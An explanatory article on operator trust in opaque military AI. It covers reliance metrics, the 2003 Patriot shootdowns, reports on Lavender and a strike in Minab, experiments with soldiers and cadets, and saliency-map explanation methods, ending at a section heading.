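# Operator trust in opaque military AI: explanation methods and criteria for withdrawing a system

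## What is an opaque military AI system, and what does trusting it mean?

Armed forces use machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, to label objects in drone video, rank possible targets and steer weapons. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how one produced the other. The operator, the person who uses or supervises the system or acts on its output, still has to decide whether to accept that output. Accepting it too readily can kill civilians or friendly troops, but an operator who is too reluctant loses the benefit of a system that may well perform better than they do. This problem is why militaries are interested in explanation methods, testing and rules for taking a system out of service.

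### Three kinds of system

Most arguments about "military AI" need a narrower term. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) surveys military uses and shows that an objection to one kind of system often does not hold for another. Operator trust is at issue in at least three kinds of system.

An image classifier labels what a picture shows. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from a Washington think tank, describes how a US military targeting platform uses such labels. In Maven, computer-vision models find and label potential targets in live satellite or drone video, and people validate the labels. More than 100,000 personnel use the system (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). If a model draws a box around a vehicle in a drone image and labels it a rocket launcher, the analyst can look at the same image and disagree.

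A decision-support system recommends or ranks options for a person to decide on. The Israel Defense Forces' Lavender system, as Wood and colleagues describe it, computes a risk score for each person from phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of residence. It then ranks people by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. The operator has no image to compare with the output, and must go back through the many small signals behind a score to check it.

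An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without human input at the time. Such weapons have existed for decades, and some newer ones carry trained models. The South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile can lock on to fixed targets in an emergency without its operator, using an algorithm that its makers trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues point out that 800,000 frames would run for less than ten hours at cinema speed, and they question whether that is enough. The comparison is loose, because well-chosen stills vary far more than consecutive film frames. But the number of frames doesn't show how well the missile performs against a camouflaged vehicle in rain. The operator's main decision with such a weapon comes before launch.

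### Why the workings stay hidden

Early decision-support software ran on decision trees that experts built by hand, and a patient reader could trace a recommendation back through the branches. In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) classify rule-based software as symbolic AI and describe it as precise and explainable.

Neural networks, the usual choice for recognising images, work differently. Each unit in a network takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a stored weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function:

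output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The first layer receives pixel values and the last produces a score for each possible label. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network labelled pictures, measures the error in its scores, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Nobody writes down what distinguishes a launcher from a lorry. What the network has learned is spread across millions of weights, each of which plays a part in classifying many different pictures. An engineer can print out every weight and still not know whether the label "launcher" came from the shape of the vehicle or from the churned mud that surrounded launchers in the training pictures. A network that relied on the mud could miss a launcher parked on tarmac.

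A system can be opaque because it is complex, because a company or state deliberately keeps it secret, or because people lack the technical knowledge to understand it. Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine thinks* distinguishes these three sources of opacity in civilian systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, and all three also exist in armed forces.

Secrecy can make even a simple, readable model opaque to an operator, if the supplier or the security rules do not allow the operator to read it. It also limits what outside researchers can learn. Wood and colleagues had to guess at the likely role of AI in some systems because so much about military design is classified. Outsiders know about Lavender mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Wood and colleagues could establish little more about Titan, a targeting truck from the American company Palantir,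 than that it uses AI for targeting and that the US Army has received two.

The remaining source of opacity is the operator's own lack of training or time. A model that its developers understand fairly well can still be opaque to a soldier after a short course. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, adds that soldiers generally work under tight time limits and often have little chance to seek outside help. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). CSIS is more optimistic about Maven and holds that its validation step allows faster targeting without loss of rigour. Which view is right depends on how many seconds an analyst gets for each label and how often analysts overturn one.

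Each source of opacity needs its own remedy. Explanation methods address complexity, but even a good explanation does little for an analyst who has four seconds to read it. Contract terms and security clearances can reduce secrecy. Courses, staffing and slower procedures help operators who lack training or time.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an operator's attitude that a system will perform as expected in a risky situation. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study of US military research on human-machine teams, describes it as confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to accomplish defined tasks. Some writers reject the word for machines because trust between people includes a belief about the other person's goodwill, and a classifier has no will. Balis and O'Neill acknowledge this objection and use a less demanding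 concept of trust, which requires positive expectations of performance but no belief about motive. This is the workable concept for a targeting tool.

Reliance is the operator's act of accepting or rejecting the output. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, stress that reliance can differ from trust. A customer may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option available. Similarly, an analyst with forty labels to clear in ten minutes may accept labels from a classifier they distrust. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more reliance on an AI system also followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = .425). Their questionnaire answers accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed the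 advice, so a force that surveys its operators' trust learns rather little about their reliance.

Trustworthiness is a fact about the system. A system is trustworthy if it performs a given task well enough, under given conditions, to deserve trust, so trustworthiness depends on the task as much as on the machine. Wood gives the example of a highly lethal attack drone. A regular unit fighting a comparable enemy might find it trustworthy, while a peacekeeping force might not, because the drone is of no use to its mission.

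Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how well the system performs in the current conditions. Suppose a classifier labels vehicles correctly 95 times in 100 over open desert and 70 times in 100 over snow. An operator with calibrated trust checks far more labels over snow. An operator who checks as few there as in the desert trusts the classifier too much, and one who returns to the desert and still checks as many as over snow trusts it too little. Konaev and colleagues count both as military risks, since excess trust leads to overreliance on limited or untested technology and too little trust leaves capable technology unused. Researchers call the corresponding tendencies automation bias (accepting a machine's output over one's own correct judgment or contrary evidence) and algorithm aversion (rejecting advice from a machine that one would take from a person).

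### Four dimensions of trust

"Do you trust this system?" is a vague question, so the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman set out to separate the kinds of trust it could refer to. In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, Malle and Ullman (2023) describe how they began by asking people to place 62 words and phrases about trustworthiness on a scale between trust in an agent's capacity and personal trust. They had expected two dimensions, but the ratings fell into four: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. The resulting questionnaire has four items for each dimension, including "predictable" for reliable, "skilled" for capable, "candid" for sincere and "principled" for ethical, according to the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024). Reliable and capable make up performance trust, while sincere and ethical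 make up moral trust.

A system can do well on one dimension and badly on another. Wood, who holds that trust does not require transparency, imagines a targeting AI that capably and reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them but takes no account of civilians nearby. It rates high on performance and low on ethics. A rival system that holds back when civilians are close will strike less reliably, and may be more ethical for that reason. Ratings can also differ among the performance dimensions. A classifier that beats any analyst in clear daylight but misses a third of the vehicles in fog is capable but not reliable. Sincerity sounds odd for a machine, but it can have a testable meaning. A display that shows 95 percent confidence for labels that are right 70 percent of the time misleads its reader, regardless of anyone's intent.

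Malle and Ullman anticipated the oddness, so their questionnaire lets people answer "Does Not Fit" to any item. People choose that answer more often for simpler robots, especially on the moral items. A later version added a fifth dimension, benevolence, after 92 participants sorted 41 trust-related terms into groups of their own choosing.

It is less clear how well people separate the dimensions when they rate an actual machine. Ullman and Malle tested 798 participants across 32 conditions in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* to find out whether each dimension registers its own gains and losses. Malle and Ullman concede that scores on the subscales tend to rise and fall together, with correlations often above .50, and that statistical analysis typically finds only two factors, performance and moral. An operator who calls a targeting system "ethical" may mean little more than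 that it works. Tests of the system are better evidence than users' ratings on questions about civilian harm or the accuracy of its confidence figures.

### When operator and system disagree

Reliance is easier to measure than trust, provided the operator commits to an answer before seeing the system's. Without that initial answer, nobody can tell whether the system's advice changed the operator's decision. Schemmer and colleagues adopt a sequence from research on human advice in which the person decides alone, sees the system's answer, and then gives a final decision.

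Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 recommendations on whether a vehicle is military or civilian, and an operator also judges each case. The classifier is right in 840 cases, and the operator's first answer is right in 740.

| Operator's first answer | System's answer | Cases | Best response | Error to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 640 | Keep the shared answer | Abandoning it |
| Wrong | Right | 200 | Switch to the system's answer | Under-reliance |
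| Right | Wrong | 100 | Hold firm | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | 60 | Look for new evidence | Taking agreement as proof |

Schemmer and colleagues base two measures on the 300 cases of disagreement. *Relative AI reliance* is how often the operator switches to the system's answer when the operator's first answer is wrong and the system is right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often the operator keeps their own answer when it is right and the system is wrong. Each is a proportion from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal.

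If the operator switches to the classifier's answer in 150 of the 200 cases and keeps their first answer in 40 of the 100, relative AI reliance is 150/200 = 0.75 and relative self-reliance is 40/100 = 0.40. Assuming the operator also keeps every answer that the classifier shares, the final decisions are right in 640 + 150 + 40 = 830 cases. That is more than the operator alone gets right (740) but fewer than the classifier alone (840). A colleague with the same first answers who switches in only 120 of the 200 cases, but keeps their first answer in 90 of the 100, scores 0.60 and 0.90. The total is then 850, which is higher than for either the colleague or the classifier alone.

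A cruder measure, the share of correct labels an operator ends up accepting, would have hidden the first operator's weakness. That operator ends up accepting 790 of the classifier's 840 correct labels, or 94 percent, but 640 of those 790 only confirmed what the operator already thought.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that sorting decisions into right and wrong reliance, as these two measures do, fails to separate errors caused by a mistaken belief about how often the system is correct from errors caused by failing to distinguish good and bad advice in a particular case. They first look at the share of disagreements in which a person sides with the system. The first operator did so in 210 of 300 disagreements, or 70 percent. An operator who always chose correctly would have done so in 200, or 67 percent. The first operator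 therefore relied on the system about the right amount but still reached the wrong answer in 110 disagreements. Telling this operator the classifier's average accuracy would not help much, because the operator needs a way to recognise the incorrect labels.

Guo and colleagues also object that neither ratio accounts for how serious the errors are. In the example, the operator gave up a correct answer 60 times and kept a wrong one 50 times. If most of the 60 were civilian vehicles that the classifier had called military, those errors are far more serious than 50 missed trucks. Guo and colleagues therefore score errors by their consequences.

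Measured values vary widely. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, crowd workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without explanations, they switched to correct advice in about 30 percent of the relevant cases and kept their own answer despite wrong advice in about 72 percent. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants without explanations overrode wrong advice only 40 percent of the time. Neither figure carries over to trained analysts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject and found that 20 used novices. These numbers are also far easier to collect in exercises than in operations, where an analyst often sees the machine's label before forming a view and the truth about a target may never be known.

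### Four responses to doubt

An operator or commander who doubts a system can respond in several ways. The mildest is to reject one output, as when the analyst decides that a vehicle is a lorry, despite the classifier's label, and goes on using the classifier. To disengage is to stop the system during a task, at once and usually for that task only. Analysts might do this if the classifier got one label after another wrong over a snow-covered valley. They would then return to the fallback, the procedure or older system that takes over, which here means searching the video themselves. An autonomous weapon already in flight may have no single output to reject, and operators can disengage it only if its designers provided for that.

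Suspending a system means taking it out of use until it meets a stated condition, such as the classifier passing a new test on winter imagery. Withdrawing a system means removing it, or one of its approved uses, from service. For example, a force might withdraw the classifier from target nomination but keep using it to count vehicles in its own depots.

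## Do operators trust these systems too much or too little?

Accounts from combat mostly describe people who accepted a machine's output too readily. Experiments on soldiers and officer cadets have found much less deference to that output, and some have found reluctance to accept it.

Automation bias can lead an operator to act on a wrong output (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission). Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that algorithm aversion can persist even when people have evidence that the algorithm is more reliable than the alternatives. A bad strike on a machine's advice doesn't prove automation bias, because the operator may have had no contrary evidence, no time to look for any, or orders to approve the strike.

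### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, classifies radar tracks by rules that engineers wrote, not by patterns learned from examples. But its crews in the 2003 Iraq War had much the same difficulty as users of a neural network. The console showed the computer's conclusions as icons, as MIT Technology Review describes, without the reasons for them. The Army psychologist John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

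Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery wrongly identified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. The battery's crew therefore believed that a missile was heading for them. They had about one minute to decide whether to engage, as Ding (2024) notes in *Machine Failing*, a study of how software development contributes to military accidents.

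The battery's crew could check very little in that minute. Friendly aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio query. FlightGlobal reported that the Tornado's set had probably lost power, although it seemed to the two men on board to be working normally. According to the British minister's report, as quoted by The Register (2004), the battery was operating on its own, and its inexperienced crew lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft. The crew fired on the Tornado, killing both airmen.

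US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures, and blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board of inquiry identified a wider range of contributory factors. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 55403* reproduces the board's list, which includes the Patriot's criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles, its rules of engagement, crew training and the battery's isolation, as well as the Tornado's own equipment.

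After this shootdown, Patriot batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. A launcher could not fire until someone returned it to ready, which apparently gave commanders the chance they wanted to check a target again before firing. Two days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

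The new procedure failed about a week later. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. As the interceptor neared the supposed missile, it switched on its seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort after launch. Hawley calls that hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

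The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, then denied them authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to request approval, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq had no more missiles for it to stop. The Army later added oversight to engagement decisions, included similar incidents in its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. According to Hawley, by 2017 it still had not lengthened training substantially, and tests of software upgrades still produced similar incidents.

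Opacity contributed to both shootdowns, but training and command decisions probably contributed more. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that operators had learned in training to trust the software and that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Crews had also spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air, according to an Army briefing in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). In the Tornado case, operators had one minute to act, which left no chance to make up for these weaknesses. The F/A-18 shootdown began with a false missile track, and a misunderstanding of the automatic mode led to the launch. An explanation of the track's classification might have exposed the false missile, but it would not have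 corrected the director's misunderstanding of what "ready" meant.

Commanders had been warned that the Patriot had trouble identifying friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board noted that identification friend or foe (IFF) systems had performed poorly in many exercises, and Ding reports that pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to them.

The Army had reasons for its confidence. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success. But it did so among some 41,000 coalition sorties. If, for illustration, the computer mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and roughly three in ten missile warnings would be wrong. A crew who know only that the system rarely misclassifies an aircraft will therefore badly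 overestimate how far to trust a missile warning. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that in the actual war, two of the 11 engagements by US batteries, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft.

Too little trust would also cause problems. Hawley argues that operators who supervise the automation too closely could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack.

Clear field cases of too little trust are harder to find. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. Ding's account fits algorithm aversion less well. Aegis data showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display had no indicator for the rate of change in altitude, so operators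 had to compare readings from different moments. The computer may also have reassigned the airliner's track number to a US aircraft that was landing, in which case anyone checking that number would have got the altitude of a descending plane. If so, the crew misread the system rather than distrusted it.

### The Lavender reports

The Israeli officers who used Lavender in Gaza were not responding to incoming missiles. +972 Magazine reported, according to summaries in Responsible Statecraft, that the system gave risk scores from 1 to 100, that approvals took a few seconds, and that officers had permission to kill up to 20 civilians for each junior operative the system flagged. *Black Box Warfare* (Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, 2026) cites reports that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign and that many operators approved its suggestions in as little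 as 20 seconds.

Kahn and colleagues consider the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike "likely incorrect", and attribute the results to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders chose to accept. Testimony about civilian casualties also points to command policy. A former legal adviser to the Israeli military told reporters, in a story carried by the NZ Herald, that in 2014 the military accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. In the Gaza war it accepted about 15 for a low-level Hamas member, according to the Israeli group Breaking the Silence, which cites soldiers' testimonies. Outsiders can confirm few of these details. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* urges caution about claims for a related system, Habsora, because of secrecy and misinformation.

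If the reports of 20-second reviews are accurate, the pace was largely a choice. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,170 hours, which 20 officers working ten hours a day could finish in a month. Adding staff would not give a Patriot crew more time to decide.

On either version of events, command policy caused most of the harm for which there is public evidence. Commanders set the threshold score, the number of civilians a strike was allowed to kill and the amount of checking required. Opacity made the policy harder to resist, because an officer with a score and a few seconds to review it has little basis for objecting. Bad data may also have done a great deal of damage, but that can't be judged without knowing how many of the people flagged were militants.

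Quick approvals don't prove that the officers trusted the software, since an officer might approve a name in 20 seconds because a superior expects it. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that when standing procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior decisions, not an individual's automation bias. More training on bias would do little to help an officer who is following such a procedure.

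### The school in Minab

US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. They used Maven together with Anthropic's language model Claude for targeting and prioritizing targets (Georgia Tech, 2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

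US officials cited in press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

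The alleged causes could all be true, and they would call for different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, the first fault was bad data. A classifier can read an old picture correctly and still lead to a strike on the wrong place. An explanation of which pixels mattered would not reveal the problem, but the date of the picture might. If someone raised a warning and others ignored it, the fault lies with command. Over-reliance on AI is the hardest of the three to establish from outside, because it would take a record of which system nominated the site, what the reviewers saw, how long they had and whether anyone doubted the target. No such record is public, so Minab can't yet count as evidence that operators trust AI too much.

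### What soldiers do in experiments

Shandler and colleagues built a replica of a military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants considered proposed strikes based on intelligence from either an AI system or human analysts. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that they were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human intelligence officers, especially when the expected collateral damage was high.

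The second experiment gave participants more detailed information. A reader who commented on Schneier's post describes strike scenarios with three points of source data. Shereshevsky writes that the added detail eliminated the gap between AI and human sources, but according to the abstract, explanatory features only reduced aversion. He gives the direction of these effects but not their size. He also reports no evidence of automation bias, and warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

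The finding is important because many legal and ethical writers assume that soldiers will defer to a machine. But it shows which source participants preferred, not whether they relied on either one correctly. Suppose participants approved 70 percent of the strikes proposed by human analysts and 60 percent of those proposed by the AI, when only half of each deserved approval. They would be averse to the algorithm and still approve too many of its strikes. A soldier who approved every strike from both sources within seconds would show no gap between them. The closing of the gap is ambiguous for the same reason, because the extra information could have helped participants accept sound AI recommendations or made them more comfortable with bad ones.

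Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring automation bias itself by recording each person's own judgment before showing any advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, looked at images of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an adversary's. The two sides' aircraft differed in the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, the cadets did ten rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time.

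The comparison group came from an earlier run of the same experiment, which Horowitz and Kahn conducted in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. In that larger sample, they found a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident, so automation bias did not simply fall as knowledge of AI rose. For the comparison with West Point, Kahn and colleagues kept only the 702 people who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The error rates below come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

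| Measure | West Point cadets | Public sample |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Average trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

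The cadets and the public reported almost the same trust in AI, but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. Some of the difference may come from skill. The public scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and knowledge of it, Kahn and colleagues still found that the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 61 percent lower.

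The figures for rejecting correct advice probably include many rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. The cadets did 1,180 easier rounds, and about four in nine, or roughly 524, came with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues count 516, so their total seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. The advice would have been correct in about 258 of the 516, and they classify 229 of those as algorithm aversion because the cadet did not switch. But cadets who were right 77 percent of the time in practice would often have had no reason to switch. Real aversion could be far less common than 44 percent, and the claim that both groups were much more prone to aversion than to automation bias is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the system.

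The cadets also switched more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when told it was still being tested (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of good calibration. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible, but the "tested" advisers in this experiment were wrong as often as the others, so a false assurance from a supplier might sway the same cadets.

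Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI and decision-making may explain the cadets' lower error rate, but they did not vary the training and say that they cannot prove it. Knowledge of AI did not significantly predict errors once they had adjusted for the other factors. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, and AI tools became much more familiar in between. Because participants always answered before seeing any advice, the experiment could not detect errors of omission.

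*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes an Australian simulation by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues in which 81 trainee officers each played a gunner covering a patrol with a remote weapon. They watched 12 film clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared carrying an object such as a rifle or a camera, and they could click a mouse to shoot. The rules allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those of an AI object detector, and others had none.

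The labels, whether right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference to the share of correct decisions. Participants did make errors that the labels could have helped with. In one series of clips, they chose correctly much less often when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle, so they were shooting people they should have spared.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants trusted their own eyes. They had also told participants beforehand that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels. With 81 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. For the correct labels in one set of clips, the estimated effect was zero with a standard error of 0.21, which is compatible with the labels raising or lowering the odds of a correct decision by a factor of about 1.5.

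### Why the field reports and the experiments disagree

The disagreement arises partly because some cases are more likely to become public than others. Investigators and journalists look into a shootdown or a bombed school, but an analyst who ignores a correct warning seldom leaves anything to investigate. Field reports therefore tend to make excessive trust look more common than it is.

High stakes are expected to make people wary of algorithms, and the Israeli participants were most reluctant when many civilians might die. But the effect also depends on who would be harmed by a mistake. A Patriot crew who dismissed a real anti-radiation missile could die within a minute, so fear pushed them towards accepting the computer's classification. An officer who declines a proposed strike on a house is in no such danger. Participants in an experiment can be scrupulous without any risk, because nobody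 dies whichever answer they choose.

Workload differs just as much. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 in a day. Staff who could examine every target in the first case would have to work faster or hire more people in the second, even if their opinion of the system stayed the same.

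Operators also have little reason to keep checking a system that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The advisers in Kahn and colleagues' own study were wrong half the time over ten rounds, so participants were unlikely to become complacent. By contrast, an Army general described the work of Patriot crews as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* describes a similar effect among drivers, who drove faster and closer to the car in front when they had anti-lock brakes.

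The same soldier might therefore reject an unfamiliar tool in the first week and approve its output without checking it by the tenth. None of the three experiments ran long enough to test this.

People may also take more care when they know researchers are watching. Another reader of Schneier's post suspected this after comparing the Israeli results with the reports of 20-second approvals. It could affect all three experiments, though it is hard to say by how much. Officers in a real operations room are watched too, but perhaps by superiors who want more targets.

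The Australian trainees could also see the person they were about to shoot, while Lavender's users had only a score. The Australian result therefore probably applies better to image classifiers than to systems that score people.

Finally, no participant in these experiments had a commander who had already set the threshold and wanted the list finished by evening. The results show that soldiers can resist a machine's advice when they are free to do so. To find out whether they do so at work, a force could run an exercise lasting several weeks, with a realistic caseload and a system that is usually right. The organizers would plant occasional errors, record each operator's judgment before showing the machine's, and vary how hard superiors press for approvals.

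## How can a target classifier or risk predictor explain an output?

Explainable AI (XAI) develops methods for showing people what led a model to a particular output. An operator could use an explanation to catch a wrong label, or to accept a right one with better reason. But the explanation must first be faithful, meaning that it matches what determined the output. Testers can check faithfulness without measuring whether operators make better decisions.

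A drone's model might combine pictures from a colour camera and an infrared camera, draw a box around a vehicle and label it "missile launcher", with a score of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. The vehicle has a hot engine and a long, barrel-shaped tube on its back, and it stands in churned mud. The label could be based on any of these, and the operator would have most reason to doubt it if it were based on the mud.

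Most explanation methods began with classifiers that give one label to a whole picture. A detector like the drone's also has to find the objects, and each box it draws needs its own explanation. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025), in *Explaining What Machines See*, counted about four times as many articles a month on explaining detectors in early 2025 as in 2022, but they describe the research as scarce compared with work on classifiers.

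### Heat maps from gradients

A heat map colours an image according to how much each part contributed to the label. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a widely used way to make one. An image network contains feature maps, grids that record where a learned pattern occurs in the picture. Grad-CAM uses the last layer of feature maps, where the patterns are complex enough to match parts of objects and the grids still preserve their position.

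The method first calculates how much the launcher score would change if each cell of a feature map rose slightly. These rates of change are the gradients. Averaging them over map *k* gives the map a weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Here y is the launcher score before the network converts it to the 0-to-1 scale, Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value in row i and column j of map k, and Z is the number of cells. The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

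L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they probably belong to other labels.

Suppose three feature maps respond respectively to long tubes, wheel ruts and canvas covers, and have weights of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3. Their values over the rear of the vehicle are 4, 5 and 1, so the heat there is 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.3 = 2.7. Their values over a patch of open mud are 0, 8 and 0, which gives 1.6. The operator would see a bright patch on the vehicle and a dimmer one on the mud, which would be some reason to look again.

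Grad-CAM is fast because it needs only one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. But its map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell is 16 pixels wide, so a distant vehicle 45 pixels long spans about three cells, too few for the operator to tell the tube from the engine beside it. Even a sharper map would show only where the evidence lies, not whether a bright patch over the rear comes from the shape of the tube, a hot exhaust or the paint.

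Selvaraju and colleagues sharpened their maps by combining them with guided backpropagation, which traces gradients back to single pixels and discards negative values on the way. The combined maps have crisp outlines, but Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that such outlines can be worthless as explanations. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a faithful map should change. Maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes in any picture without a trained model. On the launcher image, such a map would outline the tube neatly even if the network had based its label on the mud.

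Plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM passed the test, so it counts against particular methods, not heat maps in general. Two other methods gave mixed results. Randomisation scrambled the positive and negative contributions in their maps, but the maps still looked so much like the originals that anyone judging by eye would have missed the change.

Later work has narrowed the criticism further. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tested that leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the images. Its experiments used images with two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Even guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these images and passed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining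 Object Detectors* (2023) extends the tests to detectors.

Since the outcome varies with the method, the model and the task, a force would have to run the tests on the model it is buying. Passing shows only that the map depends on what the model has learned, and the map could still rank the tube and the mud in the wrong order. The European Defence Agency's working group on trustworthy AI calls interpretability "necessary for end-user confidence" in *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025). Confidence alone is the wrong goal, because an edge detector's tidy outline could inspire it too.

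### Masking parts of the image

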